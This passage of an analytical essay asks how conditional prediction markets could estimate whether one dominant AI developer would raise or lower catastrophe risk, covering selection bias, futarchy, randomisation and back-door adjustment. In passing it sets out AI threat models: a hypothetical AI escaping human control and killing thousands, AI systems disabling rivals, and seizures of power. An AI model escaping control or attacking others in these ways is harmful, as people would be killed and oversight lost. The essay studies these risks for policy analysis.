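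That figure was never tested, because Kerry won the nomination. The other case allowed a rough check. In 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election rose and fell with the S&P 500. Commentators who fitted a line through the two series inferred that his victory would raise share prices by about 20%. But economic news was moving both. After a disappointing jobs report three weeks before the election, Bush's chances immediately fell by 1.5 points and S&P futures by about 0.5%.

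Election night gave a cleaner comparison, because the news was almost entirely about who had won. Leaked exit polls cut Bush's chances from 55% to 30%, and the index fell 1%, which implies that the index would be about 4% higher if Bush won than if he lost. When the returns contradicted the polls, his chances rose from 30% to over 90% and the index gained about 1.5%, which implies a difference of 2.5%. On these estimates, the original figure was five to eight times too high. That figure came from how two prices moved together over time, not from the gap between two conditional prices, but a common cause distorts both in the same way.

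### What concentration could do to the risk

For AI, even the direction of the causal effect is disputed. The best-developed argument that concentration makes catastrophe less likely is about racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

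If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each one settles on a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much each would hate to see another win, and μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five produce 80%.

The version in which everyone can see everyone's capability is closer to the question about C. In it, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1 as before, so a developer that is far enough ahead can be completely careful. But C requires only a little over half of the world's computing power. A developer with 51% and a rival with 45% would be in a close race, whereas a leader with 40% might have no serious rival.

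In this model, adding teams doesn't always make disaster more likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Adding labs gives each one a stronger incentive to race, and total risk rises in the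 cases Gan calculates.

Gan takes the 75% as an input from another group's scenario and presents the numbers as illustrations. The result also depends on safety research making progress during the extra months, since otherwise a slower transition could mean longer exposure to dangerous systems. Gan's remedy is a rule that binds every lab, so it does not require one lab to dominate. In the model, labs that published all their capability findings at once would slow to the same pace, because none could get ahead.

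Having few competitors doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while sharing the risk of disaster. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their systems are only slightly more capable than is safe, and both race if their systems are far more capable than that. Faster progress on safety makes pausing more likely. So the same two firms could be cautious or reckless depending on conditions that a measure of concentration would not capture.

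Outside these models, the evidence for the racing argument is mostly expert opinion. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, revised their scores after deciding that quite severe harms could be traced to competition, through corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should also lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. If so, the accidents that competition does most to prevent are much too small to count as K.

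One argument against concentration is that it creates a single point of failure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of such systems, about a tenth would share humanity's values, and people might survive by allying with them. The two philosophers tentatively conclude that many systems are safer than one, although humanity could be a casualty of a long war between them.

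This argument depends on the systems failing independently. If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If all ten came from the same flawed training method, they could fail together, and the chance would stay at 10%. The argument is also about the number of different AI systems, which may differ from the number of developers.

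The other main objection is that someone could use a dominant project to seize power. Forethought thinks secret loyalties would be easier to hide in a single project's AI systems, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose them. It also doubts that a single project would be more cautious. A larger lead over China would leave more time to pause, but pausing could be politically harder if the government had created the project to beat China.

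Dominance could also provoke a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It gives reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI, since both leading countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But it suggests that a country might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

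For K, the racing argument seems stronger, provided the dominant developer's lead is secure. The case against concentration relies heavily on seizures of power, many of which K would exclude. But traders can't work out the size of the effect from these arguments, and they would also need to account for selection in their prices.

### What could bring about both

A selection channel is anything other than C's effect on K that makes risk differ between worlds with C and worlds without it. One candidate is fast growth in AI capabilities. Forethought's essay on world government argues that the faster AI capabilities improve, the more likely it is that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that rapid self-improvement could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Such rapid progress would also leave societies less time to adapt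 and developers less time to notice that a system had the wrong goals.

Faster AI development may not lead to dominance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an AI that tries to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if preparing the attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. The time each system takes to become powerful cancels out because it is the same for both. Their model covers attacks between AI systems, not shares of computing power, but the same doubt applies to C because nobody pulls ahead if every developer speeds up equally. In the running example, the jump from 20% to 70% assumes that fast growth helps the leader most.

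International tension could also make both concentration and catastrophe more likely. Forethought lists national security among the reasons a government might centralise AI development, and a government that feared its rivals might also rush out systems it had barely tested.

Some selection effects would make concentration look safer than it is. Forethought thinks that both a single project and several competing ones would need competent government to turn out well. A government that could merge several companies smoothly might also be good at enforcing safety rules. Catastrophe would then be rarer in worlds with a dominant developer, even if the merger itself did nothing to prevent it. We therefore can't assume that the true effect of concentration is always better than the gap suggests.

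The danger can also cause the concentration. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a treaty that is supposed to cut carbon emissions but does nothing. If emissions rise, the climate gets worse and frightened voters get the treaty passed. Emissions are then higher in worlds with the treaty, so a careless reader of the prices would think the treaty had raised them.

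Suppose an AI system escaped human control in 2029 and killed several thousand people. The US government might respond by nationalising the leading companies, which could leave a single project with more than half of the world's computing power. Worlds with C would then include many where AI had already proved hard to control, so K could be more likely in them than in other worlds even if nationalisation had reduced the risk. The same bias could arise without a disaster if governments nationalised the industry because they expected one.

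The dates in the running example rule out only the simplest version of this, in which K itself brings about C. Dynomight shows how little the order of events rules out, using a market on a company's share price two years from now, conditional on the company firing its chief executive next month. The later price can't cause the earlier firing, but perhaps a billionaire has just bought the company and wants to fire the chief executive and then destroy the business out of spite. The firing would then be evidence of a lower share price even if the chief executive were terrible.

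A condition coming true can also be evidence about the people in charge. Dynomight gives the example of a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. Traders put the chance at 6% overall, and at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. They thought a declaration was 5% likely, which implies a 5.4% chance of a launch without one. The no-fly zone could raise the risk directly, by leading to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, and Dynomight thinks this explanation is probably right. But a declaration could also be a sign that NATO's leaders were aggressive and therefore more likely to send tanks. Similarly, a government that let one AI developer absorb its rivals might be the kind that also takes risks with safety.

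### When the gap is the right number

The conditional price is the right estimate for anyone who learns that the condition has happened and wants to know what to expect. A resident of Warsaw deciding whether to leave the city would have been right to raise her estimate of the probability of a nuclear launch to 18% if she heard that NATO had declared a no-fly zone, whether the declaration had caused the higher risk or revealed it.

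In the running example, someone who learned only that C had occurred should raise her estimate of K from 8.56% to 11.8%. Her estimate should be 16% if she also knew that capabilities had grown fast, and 2% if she knew that they hadn't. By 2032 most people would have some idea of how fast capabilities had grown, so the 11.8% is more useful for planning today, for example when deciding how much food to stockpile in case one developer comes to dominate.

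Insurers also need the conditional probability. No insurer could pay claims after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but the same principle applies to smaller AI accidents. Suppose an insurer sells a $100 million policy against such an accident. The policy takes effect only if one developer dominates, and the chance of a claim is then 11.8%. If the policy takes effect, the insurer should expect to pay out $11.8 million. If it charged less because dominance makes accidents rarer at any given speed of growth, it would lose money, like the trader who priced only the president's influence.

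Concentration could also serve as an early warning. It is probably easier to track shares of computing power than to tell whether developers can control their systems. If the price of C rose from 40 to 60 cents and the two conditional prices stayed the same, the overall probability of K would rise from 8.56% to 9.64%. Officials could then inspect the leading developers more closely, even without knowing whether dominance caused the higher risk.

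Whether the conditional prices should stay the same depends on why C has become more likely. If the reason is signs of fast growth, K has also become more likely, and the warning is real. But if a court has approved a merger for reasons unrelated to growth, C is weaker evidence of fast growth than before. Traders should then lower the price of K given C, even though the effect of a dominant developer has not changed.

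## When a market can recover a causal effect

The selection term disappears if a lottery decides whether the condition is met. In the running example, suppose a coin toss settled C in every world. Growth would then be fast in 40% of the worlds with C and 40% of the worlds without it. With the same invented risks, K given C would cost 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.6 cents, and K given not-C would cost 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 3 = 9.8 cents. The gap would be the true effect, −2.2 points, instead of +5.4.

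Nobody can set the concentration of AI by coin toss, so people who want to use markets for decisions have looked for easier ways to recover a causal effect. Some try to keep information that arrives after prices have formed from influencing the decision. Others leave a small part of the decision to chance.

### Price, information, decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson argues that conditional prices are distorted when information appears after traders set them and the decision-maker then uses that information. He calls this distortion decision selection bias, and had discussed it in a talk as early as October 1999.

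His post *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. He draws the possible share values as an oval, with the value after a dismissal on one axis and the value if the chief executive stays on the other. Traders know only that the true values lie somewhere in the oval, but the board will know the exact point when it decides. At the centre of the oval, the shares are worth more after a dismissal, yet the market price conditional on the chief executive staying is higher than the price conditional on a dismissal.

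For example, suppose a company's shares will be worth $105 if the board dismisses the chief executive. If it keeps him, they will be worth $140 if his new product works and $60 if it doesn't, with equal odds. That averages $100, so a board that had to decide today should dismiss him. But the board will find out about the product first and keep him only if it works. Traders will therefore pay $140 for shares conditional on his staying and $105 for shares conditional on his dismissal. A director who acted on those prices today would wrongly keep him.

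Hanson drew his oval as a worst case and reports that the problem was rare across the other shapes he tried. If the board knows nothing that traders don't, traders learn nothing from its choice. He therefore suggests that the company let people who know what the board knows trade in the market, so that the price already reflects their information. He also suggests that it announce the decision just before making it, measure prices over a short period, and pay traders more for information immediately beforehand.

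### The coin experiment

The blogger Dynomight designed a case in which everyone would know the right answer but prices would still point to the wrong one. Bolton Bailey then ran it on Manifold, with one market for each of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Twenty-four hours before trading ends, everyone learns which kind coin B is. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract for heads, and cancels the other market.

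Someone who buys a coin B contract for 80 cents before the announcement is very unlikely to lose money. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to almost $1, the organiser will flip it, and she will collect $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and she will get her 80 cents back. The same is true at any price below $1.

Manifold's traders worked this out and, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, soon pushed coin B up to 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

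Dynomight concluded that futarchy does not work in general, and that its defenders must spell out the extra assumptions under which it would. One objection is that the prices were right by the end, since everyone knew what coin B was when the organiser chose. Dynomight answered with a second design, in which the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals what coin B is, and any other number changes nothing.

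The close and the announcement are now equally likely to come first. If the close comes first and B has the higher price, the organiser flips it without anyone knowing what it is, so a contract is worth 59 cents. If the announcement comes first, the contract pays $1 with probability 59%, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund. At a price of U, she breaks even when

½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

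which gives a price of about 74 cents. If the market closed before the announcement, the organiser would flip the worse coin.

Hanson accepts that both designs push the price well above 59 cents and that acting on such a price would be a mistake. He proposes avoiding the sequence. If it is uncertain when the decision will be made, the organiser can hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with the options of flipping A, flipping B, or waiting. A bet on flipping B today would then count only if the organiser flipped it today, on today's information. That bet would be worth 59 cents, and the equivalent bet on coin A would be worth 60.

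The newsletter's author thinks Dynomight's set-up is artificial, because real options don't have exactly known odds or a secret that comes out just before the market closes. He compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which republics have to guard against but which doesn't show that they fail. He also describes a later rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's traders used markets to choose their moves and beat a single opponent 4–3. He doesn't consider the match a meaningful test, and a team playing at random would win half the time.

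The part of the coin experiment that matters is realistic for AI, because governments and companies will keep learning about AI between the day a forecaster gives an estimate and the day they act. In the running example, people will know the speed of capability growth before C is settled. Hanson's remedy could help with a single dated choice, such as a vote on a merger. But C would result from years of chip purchases, court rulings and export controls, most of them made by people who ignore the market.

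### Betting on a later price

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested a different fix in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. His example is a pair of markets on economic growth under a Democratic or a Republican president. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans, who are in office:

| Alexander's example | Chance | Growth under a Democrat | Growth under a Republican | Chance that the Republican wins |
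|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |

Electing the Democrat raises growth by three points with or without oil. But oil is more likely in worlds where the Republican wins, so the conditional markets predict growth of about 5.3% under the Democrat and 3.9% under the Republican, a gap of only 1.4 points.

Alexander would add a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the first two prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil. Today's best prediction is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25% for the Democratic price and 3.25% for the Republican price, which gives the correct gap of three percentage points. The method works because the new bets pay out regardless of who wins, so the oil world gets the same 25% weight in both predictions.

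In the running example, traders could bet on the two prices of K in mid-2030. The prices would be 16 and 20 cents after fast growth, and 2 and 3 cents otherwise. The probability-weighted averages are 7.6 and 9.8 cents, the same as if a coin flip had decided C. Alexander was unsure whether his method would work when the size of the effect depends on circumstances, and he relied on AI systems for the answer that it would. The method works in this example, even though a dominant developer has a larger effect after fast growth.

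The method removes only the selection that traders can see by the chosen date. Alexander gives the example of voters who each know privately that they are doing well before any statistic shows that the economy is strong. Similarly, a government might nationalise the leading AI companies because of secret evidence that their systems are hard to control. Traders wouldn't have that evidence in 2030, so even the later prices would reflect what nationalisation implied about the danger.

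A later date would capture more of these causes, but by December 2031 it might be obvious what share each developer had, and one of the two conditions would then be almost certain to fail. Traders would earn nothing by correcting the price in that branch, even though the second market would pay out according to it. Someone with a large bet in the second market could therefore push that price up or down for a day at almost no cost.

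### When the market itself decides

Hanson also suggests basing the decision on prices alone, so that officials can't bring in their own information. Some critics of futarchy reply that the traders' information is enough to bring the bias back.

Their example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square, ten times as tall as the one near Wall Street, as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. But traders may expect the market to approve it only when the economy is strong, because a country in trouble couldn't afford the waste. A contract on national welfare, conditional on approval, would then pay out in good times, so traders would bid up its price, which would get the bull approved. Conversely, approval of a bailout suggests that a crisis is coming, so a market might reject a bailout that would help.

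Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and the market approves the bull with probability a in good times and 1 − a in bad. The price given approval then exceeds the price given rejection by

(2a − 1) × (value of good times over bad) + (effect of the bull).

If good times are worth $100 billion more than bad ones and the bull wastes its full cost, a only has to be 51%. The first term is then $2 billion, four times the waste. (These figures are invented.)

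The weakness of this argument is that it takes *a* as given, when in a pure futarchy trading would have to determine *a*. Suppose traders see rejection as a sign of bad times, so they set a low price on contracts for welfare given rejection. A rich trader who knows that the bull is a waste could buy these contracts until their price just passed the price given approval. The market would then reject the bull, her bets would stand, and she would hold contracts worth slightly more than the most she paid for any of them.

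Some of Dynomight's readers made a similar point about a market on cancer treatments. A contract on amputating the patient's left leg could trade at a high price while amputation was unlikely, because the bet would count only if scans showed that amputating was a good idea. But if the price rose so far that the doctors were about to amputate regardless of the scans, holders would sell. So although earlier prices would still be distorted, the bias should be weakest at the moment of decision, provided everyone knows when that is and nobody learns anything afterwards.

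There is little evidence from real markets. In the mid-2000s, Ford let employees bet on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them in ordinary market research. Settling the bets would have shown traders which features Ford was testing and how they did, so Ford changed the market partway through to have traders guess what other traders thought. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied these markets and found an optimism bias in contracts with low and intermediate prices.

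One critic of futarchy infers that prices were too high because of decision selection bias, with employees assuming that a feature must have some merit if managers bothered to test it. That is the critic's interpretation, not a finding by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, and it doesn't fit the results well. Results existed only for the features Ford tested, so if employees had correctly read a test as good news, their prices would have matched those results on average. The high prices suggest that employees overrated the news or were too hopeful.

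### Leaving it to a lottery

Randomising a decision lets a market recover its causal effect even when nobody knows the common causes. Hanson proposed a version of this in 2006. A decision-maker rolls two dice, and if both show a one, she tosses a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the dice show a double one and the coin lands heads, and on what will happen if they show a double one and it lands tails. The dice and the coin have no connection with the economy or anyone's private information, so the difference between the two prices is the causal effect of changing the policy.

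It is crucial that bets count only when the coin decides. The formula for the bronze bull shows why. If a coin settles a share ε of decisions but all bets count as usual, the term 2a − 1 shrinks only by a factor of 1 − ε, so a random share of 5% removes just 5% of the bias. The running example behaves in a similar way:

| How C is settled (invented numbers) | K given C | K given not-C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
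| No lottery | 11.8 cents | 6.4 cents | +5.4 |
| Coin settles 5% of worlds, all bets count | 11.5 cents | 6.5 cents | +5.0 |
| Coin settles 5% of worlds, only those bets count | 7.6 cents | 9.8 cents | −2.2 |

If all bets counted, the coin would have to settle about 70% of worlds before the gap even fell to zero.

Because random policy changes are expensive, Hanson would rather reject good proposals at random than adopt bad ones at random. He suggests that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, which he expects to give good estimates of what happens when a proposal isn't adopted. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They would, unless the proposal was almost certain to pass. If 50 of 100 proposals would fail anyway, randomly rejecting 5% of the rest adds 2.5 rejections on average. More than 95% of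 all rejections would then be ordinary ones, and bets conditional on any rejection would mostly estimate what happens after those.

A better comparison would use only the proposals that the market was about to accept. The lottery rejected 5% of these at random and let the other 95% go ahead, so any difference in price between the two groups would be a causal effect. That effect might not hold in situations where the market did not already favour the proposal.

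A more extreme proposal is to cancel 999 of every 1,000 markets. In those, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses whatever she likes, using the prices as a guide. In the remaining one, she picks an option at random and the bets stand. Random decisions are then rare enough to tolerate, but trading becomes harder.

### Who would trade and who would cheat

Suppose a sponsor sets aside $10,000 to reward accurate traders. If there is only a 0.1% chance that the bets count, the reward is worth $10 on average, too little for a professional to spend an hour on. Supporters reply that the sponsor could offer $10 million instead, since it would pay only once in 1,000 times. An insurer covering many such markets could insure each one for slightly more than $10,000. Alternatively, the sponsor could run 1,000 markets on different questions, announce that only one will count, and let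 traders use the same money in all of them.

Traders would also have to leave their stakes with the exchange when they could be earning interest elsewhere. One suggested solution is a claim that pays $1 only if the lottery selects a particular case. If the chance is 0.5%, such a claim should cost about half a cent, so a trader could back a $1,000 bet with about $5 of claims. Sellers wouldn't have to worry that buyers knew more than they did, because nobody can predict a fair lottery. Holding the lottery as soon as trading ended would also help, since most traders would get their money back before the long wait for the outcome.

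Manipulation is harder to deal with. The critic who reinterpreted Ford's markets imagines two firms competing for a government contract, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy, the second of which would do a better job. In 1% of cases a coin chooses the winner and bets count. Otherwise, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. Pork spends an amount L on keeping its own price higher. It loses this money only if the coin is used and picks Pork, a chance of 0.5%. If the contract is worth B to it, its expected gain is

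0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.005 × L,

which is positive until L reaches about 160 times B.

That figure is somewhat too high. If officials ignore the prices 20% of the time and choose the other firm, Pork would win some contracts even with the lower price. If we count only the contracts Pork gains through manipulation, the limit is about 119 times B. Pork would also accept a large expected loss in a market without a lottery. The lottery mainly turns a probable loss of less than B into an improbable loss many times larger.

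Anyone who bets against Pork can expect to gain what Pork expects to lose, but would have to match an enormous stake for a 0.5% chance of a profit. Lottery claims would cut the cost of matching a stake of 160 times B to about 0.8 times B. Pork could use the same claims, so the contest would be fairer, but the side with more to gain from the decision would still have a reason to overpay. For a large AI developer hoping to absorb its rivals, a favourable decision could be worth far more than any honest trader would stake.

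A system of payments can reveal causal effects and still let officials act on them if bets count only when a coin flip determines the decision. What officials do in the other 99% of cases then doesn't affect a contract's value, so honest traders should ignore it. The same critic goes too far in concluding that no system can do both, on the grounds that traders will always price in how officials respond.

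### What the formal results require

Conditional markets can also reward lying when traders have no stake in the decision and nobody learns anything new. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts A at 60% and B at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B, cancels the market on A, and pays her nothing. She would do better to correct A's price and push B's below 70% by pretending that B is incompetent. The manager would then hire A, reward her for the correction, and never find out that she lied about B.

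Chen and colleagues prove that a market can give every expert a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker gives each option some chance of being chosen. She can create that incentive by dividing each payment by the probability she gave the chosen option. If the market's favourite, B, gets a 95% chance and A gets 5%, she multiplies rewards for forecasts about A by 20. An expert is then paid for her forecast of A only 5% of the time, but 20 times as much, so her expected payment for it is the same whichever developer is the favourite. She therefore expects to lose money by lying about B.

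Reducing the role of chance makes this more expensive. With Hanson's market maker at b = $100 and an opening price of 50%, a sponsor can lose at most about $69 on an ordinary yes-or-no question. If the question concerns an option with a 5% chance of being chosen, the maximum loss is about $1,386, and at 0.1% it is over $69,000. The maximum grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The proof also assumes that experts care only about their expected payment for each forecast, so it doesn't rule out experts misleading other traders now to profit from their mistakes later.

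Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) turn this scoring system into tradable contracts in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 if the decision-maker chooses it and the stated outcome follows. Someone who thinks the outcome is 30% likely under that option should value the contract at 0.05 × 0.30 × $20, or 30 cents. The contract gives no refund if the decision-maker chooses something else, unlike a called-off bet.

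Two other approaches avoid random decisions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision-maker can get an honest recommendation of the best option from a single expert, for example by paying the expert a share of the result. But the decision-maker then learns only what that expert knows. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) instead has experts predict a private signal that the decision-maker already holds, such as her own noisy test of a product. She can score them immediately and then choose whichever option looks best. For AI catastrophe, she would need a private signal reliably related to the danger of concentration, and it is hard to think of one.

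All of these designs assume that experts don't care which option is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. The mayor can get an honest forecast by compensating the forecaster for the banquet hall's lost business, but only if she knows how much it matters to him. *Eliciting Information from participants with Competing Incentives and Dependent Beliefs* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) finds that nobody can guarantee honest reports when the interest is hidden. The decision-maker must trade off how much influence she gives the reports, how much she spends, and how much manipulation she accepts. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that would gain or lose a great deal from a merger, so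 a government would face a severe version of this problem.

### What chance could decide in AI policy

No government can randomly assign half of the world's AI computing power, but one could in principle use a coin toss to make a single decision that affects concentration, such as whether to approve a merger that officials considered a close call. Suppose approval would raise the probability of C from 30% to 60% and would affect K only by making C more likely. If C reduces the risk of K by 2.2 percentage points, approval reduces it by 0.3 × 2.2, or about two thirds of a point. (These numbers are invented too.) An exchange that quoted prices in whole cents might not show this difference, even though the comparison was unbiased.

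Smaller decisions would be easier to randomise. If a public computing programme had more qualified applicants than machines, it could choose applicants by lottery. Before the draw, traders could bet on how long each applicant will test its next model before release if it wins and if it loses. A funding agency could do the same with grants for safety research. A regulator could choose at random which developers to audit, and traders could bet on whether outside testers will find a serious undisclosed fault within a year, with or without an audit. In each case, the difference between the two prices would estimate the effect of the machines, the grant or the audit.

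Some of these results would bear on the arguments about C. In the racing models, a developer with a larger lead takes more care. If applicants who won extra computing power pulled ahead of their competitors and tested their models for longer, that would support one step of the argument.

Extrapolating from there to C would be a big leap, because an allocation that takes a company from 2% to 3% of the world's computing power can't show what the company would do with more than half. A company with that much might no longer need to worry about competitors and might be able to resist its government.

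Competitors would also react to each other's allocations. Suppose every developer, including the winners, tests its models for a week less because it knows that some of the others have gained computing power. The prices for winners and losers would both fall, and the gap between them would show no effect. But this shared change matters for C, because C describes the whole industry.

The outcomes would have to be common enough to measure, which rules out K. The work on insurance suggests that ordinary accidents could be a poor guide to K.

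Random audits could show whether audits work. Comparing the results at large and small developers would not reliably show how size affects safety, because size would not have been assigned at random. That comparison would have the same selection problem as the original prices.

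## How companion markets price the reasons for selection

A sponsor who can't randomize the condition can still ask traders why it might occur, and use their answers to correct for confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* sketches how this would work in its nuclear example. If Kim Jong Un's hold on power is the only common cause of the election result and an attack, one market can price his overthrow, and others can price an attack for each combination of election winner and whether he stays in power. In the example, an attack is 50% likely if he stays in power and impossible if he doesn't, whoever wins. He has a 4/7 chance of staying in power, so the method correctly gives a 2/7 risk of attack under either candidate.

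Dynomight describes a similar set of markets for a company that might fire its chief executive but worries that a recession could distort the comparison of the two options. Traders would price the company's shares in four cases, with the chief executive fired or kept and with or without a recession. Dynomight dislikes the idea.

"Companion market" is a descriptive label for an extra market of this sort, not an established term. The method comes from causal inference, the part of statistics used to estimate effects.

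### Turning causes into questions

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the selection channels.
2. For each channel, write a question about something that happens before C, and that a stranger could settle from public records.
3. Price that question in both branches.
4. Price K in each combination of C and the answer.

For fast capability growth, F, the question might be:

> On a named public test, will the best AI system at the end of 2029 complete software tasks at least 100 times as long as those the best system could complete at the start of 2027?

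The test would need tasks long enough to register the difference in 2029.

Traders don't always have to price a root cause that is too vague to settle. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that it can be enough to hold fixed one link in the chain between a hidden cause and the condition. For example, international tension is hard to define, but military spending on AI appears in government budgets. If tension makes one developer dominant only by raising that spending, a market on the spending can replace one on tension.

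In the running example, the invented price of F is 70 cents given C and 20 cents given not-C, so traders expect fast growth and a dominant developer to go together. Fast growth is therefore a possible channel for the 5.4-point branch gap, but these prices don't show how much it contributes. Suppose traders thought K was 11.8% likely with C and 6.4% likely without it, whether or not growth was fast. The prices of C, F, K given C and K given not-C would all stay the same, but F would contribute nothing to the gap.

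The third step is still useful for screening. If F had the same price in both branches, it couldn't produce a gap by itself, so a sponsor with a limited budget could spend that budget on another channel.

### The adjusted result

The fourth step supplies the missing prices. With the same invented risks as before, K costs 16 cents given C and 20 cents given not-C if growth is fast, and 2 cents given C and 3 cents given not-C if it isn't.

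Making one developer dominant at the end of 2031 wouldn't change how fast capabilities had grown by 2029. Growth would still be fast in 40% of worlds, so that is the weight to use:

P(K given do(C)) = P(K given C and F) × P(F) + P(K given C and not-F) × P(not-F).

The same formula with not-C in place of C gives the risk without a dominant developer. The risk is 7.6% with a dominant developer and 9.8% without one, the same as if a coin toss had decided C.

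On these invented numbers, dominance lowers the risk by 2.2 percentage points. Since the observed gap is +5.4, selection accounts for +7.6. (It is a coincidence that the risk with C is also 7.6%.)

Statisticians call this back-door adjustment. A back-door path is a route between C and K that starts with an influence on C, such as the route from C back to F and then forward to K. Holding F fixed blocks this path. Khamseh's *Methods for Causal Inference* illustrates the formula with the example of a medicine, where a patient's sex may affect both the chance of taking it and the chance of recovering. The formula compares recovery if everyone took the medicine with recovery if nobody did, with the same mix of men and women in both cases.

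The selection term also splits between the two branches. Growth is fast in 70% of worlds with C, compared with 40% overall, and fast growth adds 14 points to the risk in worlds with C. Selection therefore raises the price of K given C by 0.3 × 14, or 4.2 points, and lowers the price of K given not-C by 0.2 × 17, or 3.4 points.

P(F) doesn't need a separate market, because the other prices imply it: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. The other four prices are harder to get. If the exchange sold joint contracts in whole cents, the contract on C and K without fast growth would be worth 0.24 cents, which rounds to zero.

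Alexander's bets on later prices give the same result without anyone having to list the causes. Companion markets require the sponsor to list them, but they show how much each cause contributes. Someone who doubts one of the four risks can change it and redo the sum.

### How the developer became dominant

C says nothing about how a developer became dominant. It might have outgrown its rivals, bought them, absorbed them under a government order, or run a joint project under a treaty. A market on the route could ask:

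> If one developer controls more than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2031, what contributed most to the rise in its share since the end of 2026: its own purchases and construction, a merger or acquisition, a government takeover, or an international treaty?

The first answer serves as a rough measure of a capability lead, on the assumption that a company with better models can raise more money for chips. Traders could then price K for each answer:

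| Route to C (invented numbers) | Chance | K given this route |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | 22% | 14% |
| Merger | 10% | 7% |
| Nationalisation | 6% | 15% |
| Treaty | 2% | 2% |

The chances add up to 40%, and the weighted average of the risks is still 11.8%. But the 7% is more relevant to an official considering a merger, because more than half of C's probability comes from a company outgrowing its rivals without a merger.

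She still shouldn't compare the 7% with 6.4%, the risk in worlds without C. Suppose growth is fast in 40% of the worlds where a merger produces C, the same share as in all worlds. If F is the only common cause, she should compare the 7% with 9.8%, the adjusted risk without a dominant developer. The merger then appears to lower the risk, whereas comparing with 6.4% would make it appear to raise the risk slightly. If mergers happened mainly when growth was slow, the 7% would need adjusting too.

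The route can't serve as another F in the formula, because worlds without C have no route to hold fixed. A route market instead splits a vague condition into several more specific ones, each with its own selection problem.

Some of those problems may be small. Dynomight discusses Hanson's suggestion of a market on an election that counts only if the vote is very close, because the winner is then nearly random. Similarly, traders could price K on the assumption that a court splits by a single vote over a large AI merger, once with the merger approved and once with it blocked. The ruling would be less random than a coin flip, but it would probably be less related to the speed of AI progress than most other routes.

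Dynomight objects to the election version because a close result can change what happens next, for instance if one candidate would dispute a narrow loss and cause riots. Similarly, a developer that won its merger case by one vote might be more cautious than one that won easily, because its opponents would look for a reason to reopen the case.

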